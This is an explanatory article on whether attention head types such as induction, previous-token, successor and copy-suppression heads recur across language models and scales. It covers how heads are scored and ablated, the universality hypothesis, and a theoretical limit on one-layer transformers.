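# Do attention head types recur across language models and scales?

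## Attention heads, head types and the universality hypothesis

An attention head is one of many small units inside a transformer, the neural network design behind most current language models. At every position in a text, each head determines how much to read from each earlier position and what information to carry over. Researchers have found heads whose behavior can be described in a sentence and grouped them into types. For example, one type reads from the preceding word, and another continues a phrase that occurred earlier. Most of that work used a few small models with public weights. The claim that the same types also occur in other models is one case of the universality hypothesis, a wider conjecture about neural networks.

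### What a head computes

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. It first turns each token into a vector, with hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, made of several heads that run in parallel, followed by a feed-forward network (also called an MLP) that processes the vector at each position separately. Both parts compute a result from the vectors and add it to them instead of overwriting them.

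In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream. They treat it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and is the only way layers affect one another. After the last layer, a matrix turns the final vector into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the model converts the logits into probabilities.

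Only the attention heads move information from one position to another. The formula for a single head is compact in the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. Let $x_j$ be the residual stream at position $j$, as a row vector, when it reaches the head. At position $i$ the head adds

$$\text{head}(i) = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\; x_j W_V W_O$$

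and the attention weights $a_{ij}$ come from

$$a_{i} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{x_i W_Q W_K^{\top} X_{\le i}^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

where $X_{\le i}$ stacks the vectors of all positions up to $i$, and $d_h$ is the head's internal width, often 64 or 128. The matrix $W_Q$ turns the current position into a query, and $W_K$ turns every available position into a key. The dot product of query and key gives a score. The softmax then makes the scores into positive weights that sum to one, so a head cannot attend to nothing. Next, $W_V$ extracts a value from each position, the head averages the values by weight, and $W_O$ writes the average back into the residual stream.

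The four matrices affect a head's behavior only through two products. $W_Q W_K^{\top}$, the QK circuit, determines where the head attends, and $W_V W_O$, the OV circuit, determines what it writes when it attends there. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this separation by imagining a model without feed-forward networks that is run twice. The first run records the attention patterns, and the second holds them fixed, which makes the output a linear function of the input tokens. Two heads can therefore have the same QK behavior but completely different OV behavior, or the reverse, which complicates any claim that they are the same.

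The outputs of the heads in a layer are added together. Researchers can ablate a head, which means deleting its term from the sum, to see what the model loses. Because the order of the terms doesn't affect the sum, a head's number within its layer is only a label. The usual shorthand L10H7 means head 7 of layer 10, normally counting from zero.

The formula above is for multi-head attention, in which every head has its own four matrices, as in GPT-2. Many newer models, including Llama 3, use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values to save memory during generation. Heads in the same group share $W_K$ and $W_V$ and differ only in $W_Q$ and $W_O$, so they have less room to specialize than heads in GPT-2 do.

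### Five types of head

A head type is a class of attention heads that share a function, regardless of their layer or their index within it. Five types come up repeatedly in papers on universality.

| Type | Where it attends | What it writes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | The token immediately before the current one | Not part of the definition | In "the cat sat", at "sat", it attends to "cat" |
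| First-token head | The first token, whatever the content | Usually very little | In "The cat sat on the mat", at "mat", it attends to "The" |
| Induction head | The token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one | Raises the probability of that token | After "Harry Potter smiled. Harry", it attends to "Potter" and promotes "Potter" |
| Successor head | Not part of the definition | Raises the next item in an ordered series | From "Monday" it promotes "Tuesday" |
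| Copy-suppression head | An earlier token that the model is about to predict | Lowers the probability of that token | After "All's fair in love and", it attends to "love" and demotes "love" |

These definitions rest on different parts of the head. An attention pattern is enough to identify a previous-token head, which some papers call a 1-back head, whereas successor heads are identified by their OV circuits. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) pass the vector for a token such as "Monday" through the model's first feed-forward network and then through a head's OV circuit, and check whether "Tuesday" scores higher than the other days. The procedure assumes that the head attends to "Monday" and does not test when it does so in ordinary text.

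Copy suppression involves both halves of the head and the rest of the model. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) reports that L10H7 in GPT-2 small suppresses a token only when it has already appeared in the context and earlier components predict it again. The head then attends back to that token and reduces its logit, which leaves more probability for "war" in the example above.

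First-token heads produce the pattern known as an attention sink. Ferrando and colleagues trace one explanation back to work on the older model BERT: when a head's specialized function does not apply, its attention weights must still sum to one, so they go to a position whose value vector is small and changes little. Elhage and colleagues observed that their induction heads attend to the first token whenever the current token has no earlier occurrence, so an induction head looks like a first-token head on text without repetitions.

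A head's label doesn't necessarily cover everything the head does. Ferrando and colleagues cite an analysis of GPT-2 small which concluded that most heads perform several tasks and only about 10% perform a single one. The label "successor head" is best read as "a head that does succession, perhaps among other things".

### How two heads make an induction circuit

Induction, the standard example of attention heads working together, takes two heads in different layers. It applies to sequences of the form A B ... A, where A might be "Harry" and B "Potter".

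In an early layer, a previous-token head at the position of "Potter" attends to "Harry" and adds a vector encoding "Harry" to the residual stream there. That position now encodes both its own token and the preceding one. When "Harry" appears again, the induction head in a later layer forms a query from it. The head's keys draw on the part of the residual stream that encodes the preceding token, so the query matches the key at "Potter" rather than the one at the first "Harry". The OV circuit then copies "Potter" to the current position and raises its logit.

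The algebra is short. Suppose the previous-token head puts all its weight on the preceding position, and call its OV matrix $P$. The vector at position $j$ becomes $x_j + x_{j-1}P$. Leaving aside the scaling, and whatever the first head added on the query side, the induction head's score for attending from $i$ to $j$ is

$$x_i W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top} \;+\; x_i W_{QK} P^{\top} x_{j-1}^{\top}$$

with $W_{QK}$ standing for $W_Q W_K^{\top}$. The second term compares the current token with the token *before* position $j$. If $W_{QK}P^{\top}$ gives high scores to identical tokens, attention goes to the position just after an earlier copy of the current token. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, since the output of one head enters the keys of another.

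A model with a single attention layer has no earlier head to supply the second term, and Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two layers. They also ran a two-layer model on a random sequence of tokens repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the right positions, even though the statistics of English don't predict a random sequence. This is good evidence that the heads apply a rule rather than look up stored word pairs.

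Models can build the circuit in more than one way, however. Some two-layer models developed an early head that attends slightly further back than the previous token, presumably so that later heads can match a longer stretch of text. Elhage and colleagues note that a second algorithm for induction becomes available when a model adds position information to the residual stream, as GPT-2 does. Models with rotary position encoding, such as Pythia and Llama, apply position inside the attention computation and cannot use that algorithm.

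*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by their behavior because the weights of larger models are much harder to read. On repeated random tokens, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). A head can pass both tests even if no one has traced the previous-token head that feeds it.

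### The universality hypothesis

The universality hypothesis came to this line of work from research on image recognition. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three claims about neural networks that they called speculative: that networks consist of understandable features, that weights connect these features into circuits, and, in the claim called universality, that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks."

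Olah and colleagues used an analogy from biology to explain why universality matters. If every species had cells with entirely different organelles, a general science of cells would make little sense, and biologists would study a few important species one at a time. Likewise, if universality were mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a handful of socially important models and hope that these stopped changing every year. If it held in the strongest sense, they could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and recognize its entries in each new network. Olah and colleagues also allowed for intermediate cases, in which only some lessons transfer.

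"Zoom In" acknowledges that its evidence for universality is thin. It found two kinds of low-level feature in several vision architectures, detectors for curves and detectors for boundaries between fine and coarse texture. By the paper's standard, correlated activity is not enough to show that two models share a feature, since a fur detector and a dog-body detector will often respond to the same pictures. Proper evidence would identify the feature itself in many models and then show that the same pattern of weights builds it each time. Few studies of attention heads meet that standard in full.

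Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, distinguished two forms of the hypothesis after reverse-engineering small networks that had learned a family of algebra tasks. Strong universality is the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all models with similar training. Weak universality is the claim that models share only common principles, which each model implements with a somewhat arbitrary selection of features and circuits. Under the strong form, a circuit diagram from one model predicts the diagram of another with similar training, whereas under the weak form it shows only some of the possible circuits, and the other model may use different ones.

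The weak form is easy to satisfy if the set of possible solutions is left unspecified. Chughtai and colleagues could specify theirs in full because mathematics gives a complete list of the possible solutions to their tasks. No such list exists for language, and the five types above are only the ones people have noticed and named. Gould and colleagues claim only a weak form of universality for successor heads. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026), Bali, Stanley and colleagues still described the choice between strong and weak universality as unresolved.

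### Why the answer matters

Head-level research needs access to a model's weights and internal activations. Companies with closed models generally sell access only to the outputs, so outsiders cannot read attention patterns or delete heads. The research therefore concentrates on open model families. GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) is the oldest, and its small version, with 12 layers of 12 heads and 124 million parameters, is the field's standard test model. Pythia (EleutherAI) ranges from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and includes checkpoints from throughout training. The Allen Institute for AI also publishes the training data for its OLMo models. Qwen (Alibaba) and Llama (Meta) are closer to the models that people use.

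Chughtai and colleagues argue that if universality holds, what researchers learn from small models will carry over to the ones in practical use. If it fails, they argue, small models may still teach some general principles, but researchers should shift their effort to automated methods that work directly on large models. The evidence is weakest for large models, the models that matter most in practice. Olsson and colleagues argue that induction heads account for most of a model's ability to learn from its context, but they rate their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models and as medium and correlational for large ones.

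Bali and colleagues worry that circuits may differ between training runs even within a single architecture. For example, a model trained on data about a disease might contain a circuit that seems to explain a diagnosis. If retraining from a different random initialization produces a different circuit, the first may reveal nothing about the disease.

### Four questions in one

The claim that two models have the same attention head can mean several things. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five ways in which components of two models may correspond: their function, their position, when they appear in training, their relations to other components, and the region of weight space they occupy.

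Does the type exist in the model? This is the minimal claim. It requires only that some head, anywhere, meets the definition.

Head numbers are arbitrary, so the position of a head type is compared across models by layer. Trott distinguishes absolute position (always layer 3, for example) from relative position (always near the middle). Two models of different depth can agree on one and not on the other.

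Two induction heads may pass the same behavioral test but use different mechanisms, with one relying on a previous-token head and the other on position information. Identifying the mechanism requires tracing connections between heads or comparing weights, which takes far more work than recording attention.

Knowing a head's type is also not enough to know what it contributes to a task. For example, the sentence "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". In the circuit that Ferrando and colleagues describe for GPT-2 small, induction heads help to signal that "John" has occurred twice, but they do not supply the answer. Later heads use the signal to steer copying away from "John". Researchers usually test such a role by ablation, but this can understate a head's importance. When McDougall and colleagues removed the heads that copy the correct name,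 later heads partly compensated. Two copy-suppression heads accounted for 39% of that compensation because they had less to suppress.

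## How heads in different models are judged to be the same type

Researchers can't match heads across models by index, because the index is only a label. Instead, they use scores computed from attention patterns or weights, the effect of removing or altering a head, and direct comparison of attention matrices between two models. These tests can pick out different heads, so a count of "induction heads" means little without knowing which test was used.

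### Trott's five axes of correspondence

Trott took his approach from neurophysiology. Researchers in that field sort neurons into types by comparing their gene expression, function, timing and wiring, even though the circuits of individual animals differ in detail. The table describes his five axes for language models.

| Axis | What the two models share | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Each has a head that meets the same functional definition, wherever it sits | Both models contain a head that attends to the preceding token |
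| Positional | The heads sit in the same layer, or at the same relative depth | The heads sit halfway through each model |
| Developmental | The heads form at a similar point in training | The heads form after 2 billion tokens |
| Relational | The heads connect to other components in the same way | The heads sit one layer after the heads that feed them |
| Configurational | The heads occupy a similar region of weight space | The heads' weights form the same geometric structure |

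Trott considers induction heads a promising case because earlier work supports a match on every axis except the configurational one, for which he cites nothing. He treats the relational match as true by definition, but this is correct only if the definition of an induction head includes the previous-token head. Under the behavioral definition that Olsson and colleagues use, the relational match has to be tested.

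One objection to the scheme is that function alone should settle whether two circuits are the same. Trott mostly agrees, writing that function is the minimal standard and probably the only strictly necessary axis, because different systems often perform the same computation in different ways, as they do in evolution. But he argues that the other axes are still informative. If two circuits meet the same definition but form at different times, researchers can ask whether the delay goes with some other difference between the models, such as size. Agreement on several axes also makes a functional match more credible. On this view, however, a mismatch in position or timing never disqualifies a head, so a claim of recurrence depends mostly on how good the functional test is.

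### Scores from attention patterns

The cheapest functional test is to run a model on some text and record where each head attends. Let $A_h(i,j)$ be the attention that head $h$ pays from position $i$ to position $j$. For a text of $n$ tokens, Trott's previous-token score is

$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i,\,i-1)$$

The measure is the average share of its attention that a head gives to the preceding token. Trott computed it on English short stories, for copies of Pythia trained from different random seeds. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, which traces heads to the training text that formed them, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) average the same quantity over random tokens, so that particular words cannot produce the pattern.

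The prefix-matching score for induction heads needs a text with repetition. Take a block of $L$ random tokens and write it twice. At position $L+i$ the current token is a copy of token $i$, so an induction head should attend to position $i+1$:

$$\text{PM}_h = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{i=1}^{L-1} A_h(L+i,\; i+1)$$

Chen and colleagues use blocks of 8 to 20 tokens and average over 100 sequences. In their Pythia models the score starts at about 0.1, and they consider induction established once it reaches 0.4 to 0.5. Olsson and colleagues explain that random tokens are used because, on ordinary text, a head that attends to any earlier word that might plausibly come next would also look like an induction head.

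Neither score measures what the head writes. A head that attended to the right token but lowered that token's probability would get the same prefix-matching score as one that copied it. Trott therefore describes the attention pattern as necessary but not sufficient for calling a head a previous-token head.

The choice of formula matters too. Besides averaging the attention a head pays to the previous token, Trott tried dividing it by the attention the head pays to its own position. The two measures correlated at 0.68 or more in every model. Switching measures changed his findings about where the heads are located but not about when they form. He preferred the plain average because it needs no arbitrary baseline.

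### Scores from weights and outputs

What a head writes can be read from its weights without running any text. Let $W_E$ be the matrix that turns tokens into vectors and $W_U$ the one that turns the final vector into logits. The full OV matrix of a head is

$$M_h = W_E\, W_V W_O\, W_U$$

For an attention head $h$, the matrix $M_h$ has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, and the entry for tokens $s$ and $t$ is the amount by which attending to $s$ raises the logit of $t$. Ferrando and colleagues explain that a common test for copying is to count the positive real eigenvalues of $M_h$. If $vM_h = \lambda v$ with $\lambda > 0$, then attending to the mixture of tokens $v$ raises the logits of that same mixture.

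The test describes mixtures, though, and single tokens can behave differently. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal, and the diagonal holds each token's effect on its own logit. A large positive total means that the head copies on average, which leaves room for many tokens that it doesn't copy. A copy-suppression head has the opposite signature, and Ferrando and colleagues report that such a head can suppress almost any token in the vocabulary when it attends to it. The test for successor heads reads the same kind of matrix, with the first feed-forward network included:

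$$M_h^{\text{succ}} = \text{FFN}_1(W_E)\, W_V W_O\, W_U$$

Weight-based scores don't depend on a choice of prompts, which helps when the models being compared had different training data, but they cannot show whether the head ever attends to the relevant tokens. They also rely on the assumption that the head reads something close to the raw token vectors. That is reasonable in a two-layer model but doubtful in layer 20 of a large one, after many feed-forward networks have added to the residual stream. Olsson and colleagues dropped eigenvalue tests when they moved to larger models.

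What replaced them is a copying score computed on actual text. It takes the vector that the head really adds at position $i$ and measures its direct effect on the logit of a token $y$:

$$c_h(i,y) = \Big(\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O\Big) W_U[:,y]\; -\; \text{the mean of the same quantity over the vocabulary}$$

Olsson and colleagues subtract the mean because adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. The score covers a head's attention and output together, but it includes only the output's direct effect on the logits, not effects that arise when later layers transform that output.

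*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) uses prefix matching and copying together to check that the heads it studies, which respond when a prompt names a favored answer, are not ordinary induction heads. It scores all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and requires an induction head to exceed the 95th percentile on both scores. Seven heads do, and none of them is among the ten under study. Because the cut-off is relative, about 51 heads will exceed it on each score in any model with 1,024 heads, whether or not the model does induction, and two or three would exceed it on both by chance if the scores were unrelated. Such a test can rank heads within one model, but it is poorly suited to showing that another model lacks the type.

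Chen and colleagues compared an attention-only probe with a full-head probe as ways of selecting training data. Their method estimates how much each training sample contributes to a chosen score for a chosen head. They ran it with the prefix-matching score, which depends only on the QK circuit, and with the logit that the head gives to the token it should copy, which depends on all four matrices. They then retrained the model with extra copies of the top-ranked samples. The samples chosen by the prefix-matching score promoted the induction head less, and Chen and colleagues conclude that matching the right prefix is only part of what an induction head does. Because the experiment did not classify heads, it is indirect evidence that attention scores misclassify them.

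### Removing a head or replacing its pattern

For their ablation test, Chen and colleagues build prompts in which a random triple A B C appears once, followed by some other tokens and then by A B, so that the correct next token is C. The score is the drop in the logit of C when they set the head's output to zero:

$$\Delta_h = \ell_{\text{clean}}(C) - \ell_{\text{ablated}}(C)$$

For the main induction head of Pythia-14M, this score rose during the same stretch of training as the prefix-matching score, and both responded in the same way to adding or removing training data. The attention score, which takes little compute, was therefore a good proxy for this one head in a very small model.

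Ablation also has problems, and Olsson and colleagues describe two that arise in models with feed-forward networks. Removing a head may shift the inputs of some neurons and break them, even though the head had no meaningful part in the task. Or a later feed-forward network may use two heads but work with either one alone, so removing one appears harmless.

Removing heads one at a time can greatly understate their importance. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, trained a 51-million-parameter model to recall a codeword from earlier in the text and found four heads in its first layer that were mostly responsible for this recall. Removing them one at a time lowered accuracy by 1, 4, 7 and 25 percentage points, while removing all four together lowered it by 69. A survey that removed heads only one at a time would have ranked three of the four as minor.

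Ablation alone does not identify a head's type either. In Pythia 1B, Xu removed the three heads with the strongest induction pattern, and accuracy on an induction test fell from 4.05% to 0.25%. Removing eight previous-token heads, none of them among those three, reduced it to zero. Induction needs both types, so a drop in accuracy does not show which type was removed. Ablation also takes more compute in larger models. Olsson and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to ablate every head rises with the 1.33rd power of the number of parameters, so a model ten times larger needs about 21 times as much.

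A more informative intervention keeps the head and replaces its attention pattern with the ideal pattern for its supposed type. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, reported doing this in two-layer models without feed-forward networks. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token. The share of the head's contribution that the ideal pattern recovers is

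$$\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{ablated}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{ideal}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{ablated}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{original}}}$$

Replacing the attention pattern of previous-token heads with the one their label describes recovered 99% of the effect, so the label describes their attention almost completely. For induction heads, a pattern that attended to exact matches and to the first token recovered about 65%, and letting it also match on two preceding tokens added another 10 points. The textbook definition of induction is therefore a less complete description of the attention of induction heads. The substitution leaves the OV circuit unchanged, so it tests only where a head attends and not what it does with the information it reads.

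### Matching heads without naming them

All these methods start from a type that someone has already described. The alternative is to run two models on the same text and, for a given head in one, find the head in the other with the most similar attention matrix. Bali and colleagues do this with cosine similarity for models trained from different seeds. This approach can match heads that nobody has named.

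Comparing attention matrices directly works best between near-identical models. Two matrices line up only if both models split the text into the same tokens, and different model families usually don't. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) compares three families on task-specific patterns, using only prompts that all three models split into the same tokens. This is practical for short templates but much harder for ordinary prose.

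First-token attention can also make unrelated heads look alike. If two heads each put 0.9 of their attention on the first token and the remaining 0.1 on a single other token, different for each head, their cosine similarity at that position is $0.81/0.82$, or about 0.99, even though their content-dependent attention does not overlap. The procedure also returns a best match where no real counterpart exists, because some head always has the highest similarity. Like every attention-based score, cosine similarity does not measure what the heads write.

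### Xu's screen-and-ablate procedure

Most large comparisons combine several tests. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* describes the most explicit procedure. Xu applied it to models ranging from 51 million parameters to OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token.

It begins with a ranking that needs no named type. At each training checkpoint, Xu collects a head's output at the same position across many prompts and computes the singular values $\sigma_i$ of the resulting matrix. The participation ratio is

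$$\text{PR} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

Xu ranks heads using a measure that is close to 1 if a head writes in the same direction whatever the prompt, and higher if its output varies with content. Xu sums the excess over 1 across training, on a logarithmic scale of tokens seen, so the heads whose output has depended on content for a long time rank highest. These heads can be of any type. In a 124-million-parameter model with the GPT-2 architecture, the top six for an induction test included three previous-token heads.

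A screen then assigns types. For each head Xu measures attention to the target positions of six patterns:

- induction, the token after an earlier occurrence of the current one;
- previous token;
- duplicate token, an earlier occurrence of the current one;
- first token;
- self, the current position;
- local, the average over the positions two to five tokens back.

A head's selectivity for a class is its score divided by a baseline. The head belongs to the class for which its selectivity is highest, provided that selectivity is at least 30. Xu ablates only heads with a selectivity of at least 50 for induction or 100 for previous-token attention.

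Finally, Xu removes the group and measures accuracy on 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens in which a random pair A B occurs once and A later appears again. As a matched-random control, Xu removes the same number of randomly chosen other heads from the same layers, to test whether removing any few heads there would do as much damage. Removing every head in those layers gives an upper limit on the damage.

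The 50-fold threshold came from one model, Pythia 410M, in which removing all heads above it reduced induction accuracy to zero. Xu first applied it to three larger models and later checked it by trying thresholds of 2, 10, 30, 50 and 100 in each.

| Model | Heads at 50× or more | Accuracy before and after removing them | Cut-off at which the effect levels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 3 of 128 | 4.05% to 0.25% | 10× to 30× (11 to 6 heads) |
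| OLMo 1B | 3 of 256 | 1.00% to 0.05% | 100× (2 heads) |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4 of 256 | 4.80% to 0.00% | 30× to 50× (4 heads) |

The threshold works well as a common default because it captures at least 94% of the effect in every model. It is less suited to counting heads, since Pythia 1B has three, six or eleven induction heads depending on the cut-off. Xu also tried a statistical floor, counting every head whose induction selectivity exceeds the 99th percentile of values for random target positions. About 33 heads in Pythia 1B, 12 in OLMo 1B and 70 in OLMoE meet that standard, although the three models have similar counts at 50×.

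The accuracies in the table are also very low to begin with. OLMo's 1.00% is 20 correct answers out of 2,000, and 0.05% is a single correct answer. Some of the controls are also noisy. In OLMoE, removing random heads already eliminated 3.5 of the 4.8 points. In Pythia 1B, one random draw for the 10× group raised accuracy to 36%, while eight further draws averaged 8% and ranged from under 1% to 28%. Xu could not find the cause and recommends at least five draws whenever the effect of random removal is large or has an unexpected sign. The companion paper uses ten draws.

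### What the selectivity ratio measures

The thresholds depend on the baseline, and the printed formula for it cannot be the one behind all the published values. For a text of $T$ tokens and a pattern with $k$ target positions, Xu defines

$$\text{sel} = \frac{\text{attention to the target positions}}{1/(T-k)}$$

The denominator is the attention that each other position would receive if the head spread its attention evenly over them. In a 256-token text, a head that gives 0.2 of its attention to a single target has a selectivity of $0.2 \times 255 = 51$, just enough to count as an induction head. To reach the 100-fold threshold, it would have to give the target 0.39. Selectivity also depends on the text length $T$. In a text of 1,024 tokens, the same 0.2 share gives a selectivity of 205, so thresholds do not carry over between studies that use texts of different lengths.

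A head that put all its attention on one target would score 255, the maximum. But Xu reports previous-token selectivities of 27,776 for a head in the 124-million-parameter model, 81,792 for one in Pythia 160M, and about 98 million for one in Pythia 1B. The denominator must therefore be the head's measured attention elsewhere. Xu's analysis of the 51-million-parameter model does use a measured baseline of this kind, about 0.003 per position.

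With a measured baseline, the result depends on whether the first token counts among the other positions, which the definition doesn't specify. If it does count, the ratio for a single target that receives attention $a$ is $255a/(1-a)$. An attention of 0.2 then gives a score of about 64, and 0.99 gives about 25,000. Heads with extreme scores attend to almost nothing except the preceding token, and their scores differ because of how close to zero their remaining attention is.

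Excluding the first token from the baseline inflates the selectivity ratio when a head attends heavily to that token. Suppose a head puts 0.2 of its attention on the target, 0.79 on the first token, and 0.01 on the other 254 positions together. The baseline falls to 0.00004 and the selectivity rises to about 5,080. Even a head with 0.98 on the first token and only 0.01 on the target would score 254 and pass every threshold. In the three larger models, most heads attend mainly to the first token, from 54% in Pythia 1B to 78% in OLMo 1B. Differences in selectivity across such models could therefore partly reflect differences in how strongly they attend to the first token.

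A minimum on the raw attention removes the problem, and Xu uses one in the companion paper for a head type from the indirect object identification task, the Mary-and-John example of the previous section. There, a name-mover head attends from the last position to "Mary", and an S-inhibition head attends to "John" and weakens it as an answer. Write $A_{\text{IO}}$ for the attention to "Mary", and $A_{S1}$ and $A_{S2}$ for the attention to the two occurrences of "John". The scores are

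$$\text{name-mover} = \frac{A_{\text{IO}}}{\max(A_{S1}, A_{S2})}, \qquad \text{S-inhibition} = \frac{\max(A_{S1}, A_{S2})}{\max(A_{\text{IO}}, \varepsilon)}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. An S-inhibition head must score at least 2 and also give "John" at least 0.1 of its attention. The name-mover score has no such minimum, so a head that barely looks at either name can still rank high. A high score does not establish that the model relies on the head, either: Xu found cases in which heads with the right pattern had no causal part in the task.

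### Heads with several roles and roles with several heads

Assigning each head to its best class works only if each head has one main function. Head L11H14 of Pythia 410M scores 287 for first-token attention and 124 for induction. Classifying it by its best class would therefore miss it as an induction head, even though removing it alone halves induction accuracy. Xu separately screens all heads for induction, whatever their best class, which is essential in models where first-token attention dominates. The overlap extends to task-specific roles. L12H8 in OLMo 1B and L12H14 in OLMoE belong to their models' induction groups and also rank among the top name-mover candidates.

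A role can also be spread across many heads. The strongest induction head in the 124-million-parameter model has a selectivity of 681, while the strongest in Pythia 410M reaches only 203. But Pythia 410M has 11 heads above the threshold, compared with 6 in the smaller model. Removing three of the more obvious ones lowered its accuracy from 3.7% to 0.85%, and only removing all 11 brought it to zero. Studies that compare only the strongest head in each model will miss this difference and can make the larger model appear to do less induction.

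Labels also change with the test. Xu reclassified the leading heads of the 124-million-parameter model using five different positions in the text. Seven of nine previous-token heads and 11 of 14 heads that attend to their own position kept their label at all five. About a fifth of the labels assigned from a single position were therefore unreliable, mostly because these two classes were confused with each other. The choice of text can matter just as much, because induction heads look like first-token heads when nothing in the text repeats. Trott found previous-token attention remarkably consistent across stories, but the same consistency should not be expected of a type that depends on repetition. For the billion-parameter models, Xu used one fixed set of sequences and did not systematically test how much the labels depend on it.

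Even a correct label for a head applies only to the version of the model that was tested. When Chen and colleagues altered the training data of Pythia-14M, no head's induction score changed by more than about 0.1, and the induction heads remained so. In Pythia-160M, one head's score fell by 0.26 and it stopped behaving like an induction head, while others grew stronger. They suggest that larger models redistribute such roles among redundant heads, but leave the question open.

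## Theory and toy models: when a task forces the same solution

Models learn induction heads during training. If these heads appear in models that different groups trained separately, then the task, the architecture or both must push training toward them. There is a good theoretical case that this happens for copying, but also a good case that the same task allows several solutions.

### Why training should favor copying

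Text repeats itself. A novel that mentions "Dursley" once will probably mention it again, and a program reuses its variable names. Predicting these repetitions lowers the model's loss, so training favors a component that does it well. Olsson and colleagues compare an induction head to a nearest-neighbor method, which looks for an earlier case similar to the present one and predicts the same outcome. Its predictions should improve as the context grows, because it has more cases to search.

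An attention head can copy easily, because it only has to attend to a token and raise that token's own logit. In a one-layer model without feed-forward networks, Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads were copying to a significant degree, judging by their eigenvalues. These heads attend to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next. For example, the tokenizer sometimes splits "Ralph" into "R" and "alph", and a head at "R" may attend to an earlier, unsplit "Ralph" and predict "alph". This works only for combinations the model learned in training, a limit that induction heads don't have.

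Induction needs few components beyond those required for simple copying. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two attention layers with one head each, and no feed-forward network, are enough for basic induction. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) gives an explicit construction of this kind.

A model can also stop relying on a cruder solution once it learns a better one. In the two-layer models of *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), first-layer heads at first lowered the loss directly, perhaps by using learned word combinations. Then induction heads formed and accuracy rose to 99.99%. After that, removing the first layer's direct contribution to the output, but not its input to the induction heads, reduced accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

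In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Tom Lieberum reported that models easily learn induction on synthetic data with a context of only four tokens. He suspected that the context length needed depends on how useful induction is for the data, not on the model. If he is right, removing repetition from the training data should remove much of the reason for induction heads to form.

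### What a single attention layer can't do cheaply

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, define the task exactly. At every position, the model must output the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a blank symbol if there was none. They prove that a one-layer transformer can do this for inputs of $n$ tokens only if

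$$h\,m\,p \ge c\,n$$

where $h$ is the number of heads, $m$ the embedding dimension, $p$ the number of bits of precision, and $c$ a positive constant. With two layers, $h$ and $m$ can stay fixed while $p$ grows only with $\log n$. The one-layer model therefore has to be exponentially larger.

The proof uses a game between two players. Alice has $k$ bits, $f_1$ to $f_k$, and Bob has an index $i^*$. Alice sends Bob one message, after which he must name the bit $f_{i^*}$. She doesn't know which bit he wants, so her message has to contain at least $k$ bits. Now they put their information into one sequence:

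$$e_1, f_1, e_2, f_2, \ldots, e_k, f_k, ?$$

Bob sets $e_{i^*}$ to "?" and all his other symbols to 0. The final "?" then has exactly one earlier occurrence, right before $f_{i^*}$, so a model that solves the induction task outputs the bit Bob needs.

Bob could run the model himself if he knew what Alice's bits contribute to it. In a one-layer model, each head's output at the last position is a weighted average over the tokens, which splits into Alice's part and Bob's. For each head, Alice only has to send the average value vector of her tokens and the logarithm of their total weight. Across all heads, this takes a fixed multiple of $hmp$ bits. That total must be at least $k$, because the players can't win the game with a shorter message. Since $k = (n-1)/2$, the size of the model must grow at least in proportion to the length of the input.

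A larger feed-forward network doesn't help, because the proof holds for any function applied to the result at the last position. The obstacle is that no earlier head has marked whether $f_i$ follows a "?". Olsson and colleagues avoided this obstacle with "smeared key" models, which mix the preceding token into each key so that a transformer of any depth can express induction heads.

The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests, and it doesn't rule out a one-layer model with the dimensions of GPT-2 small at GPT-2's context length of 1,024 tokens. Such a layer has 12 heads and an embedding dimension of 768, so $hmp$ is about 147,000 at 16-bit precision, far above the context length. When such models fail to learn induction, the obstacle may be training rather than capacity. Sanford and colleagues note that in the *Birth of a Transformer* experiments, one-layer models were hard to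 train on an induction task that two-layer models could learn.

The result makes induction heads unlikely in the first layer of a deep model. It doesn't establish which later layer they should occupy, whether training will produce them, or whether the two-head circuit is the only option. It also concerns a model that gets every position right, whereas copying helps a language model even if it only works most of the time.

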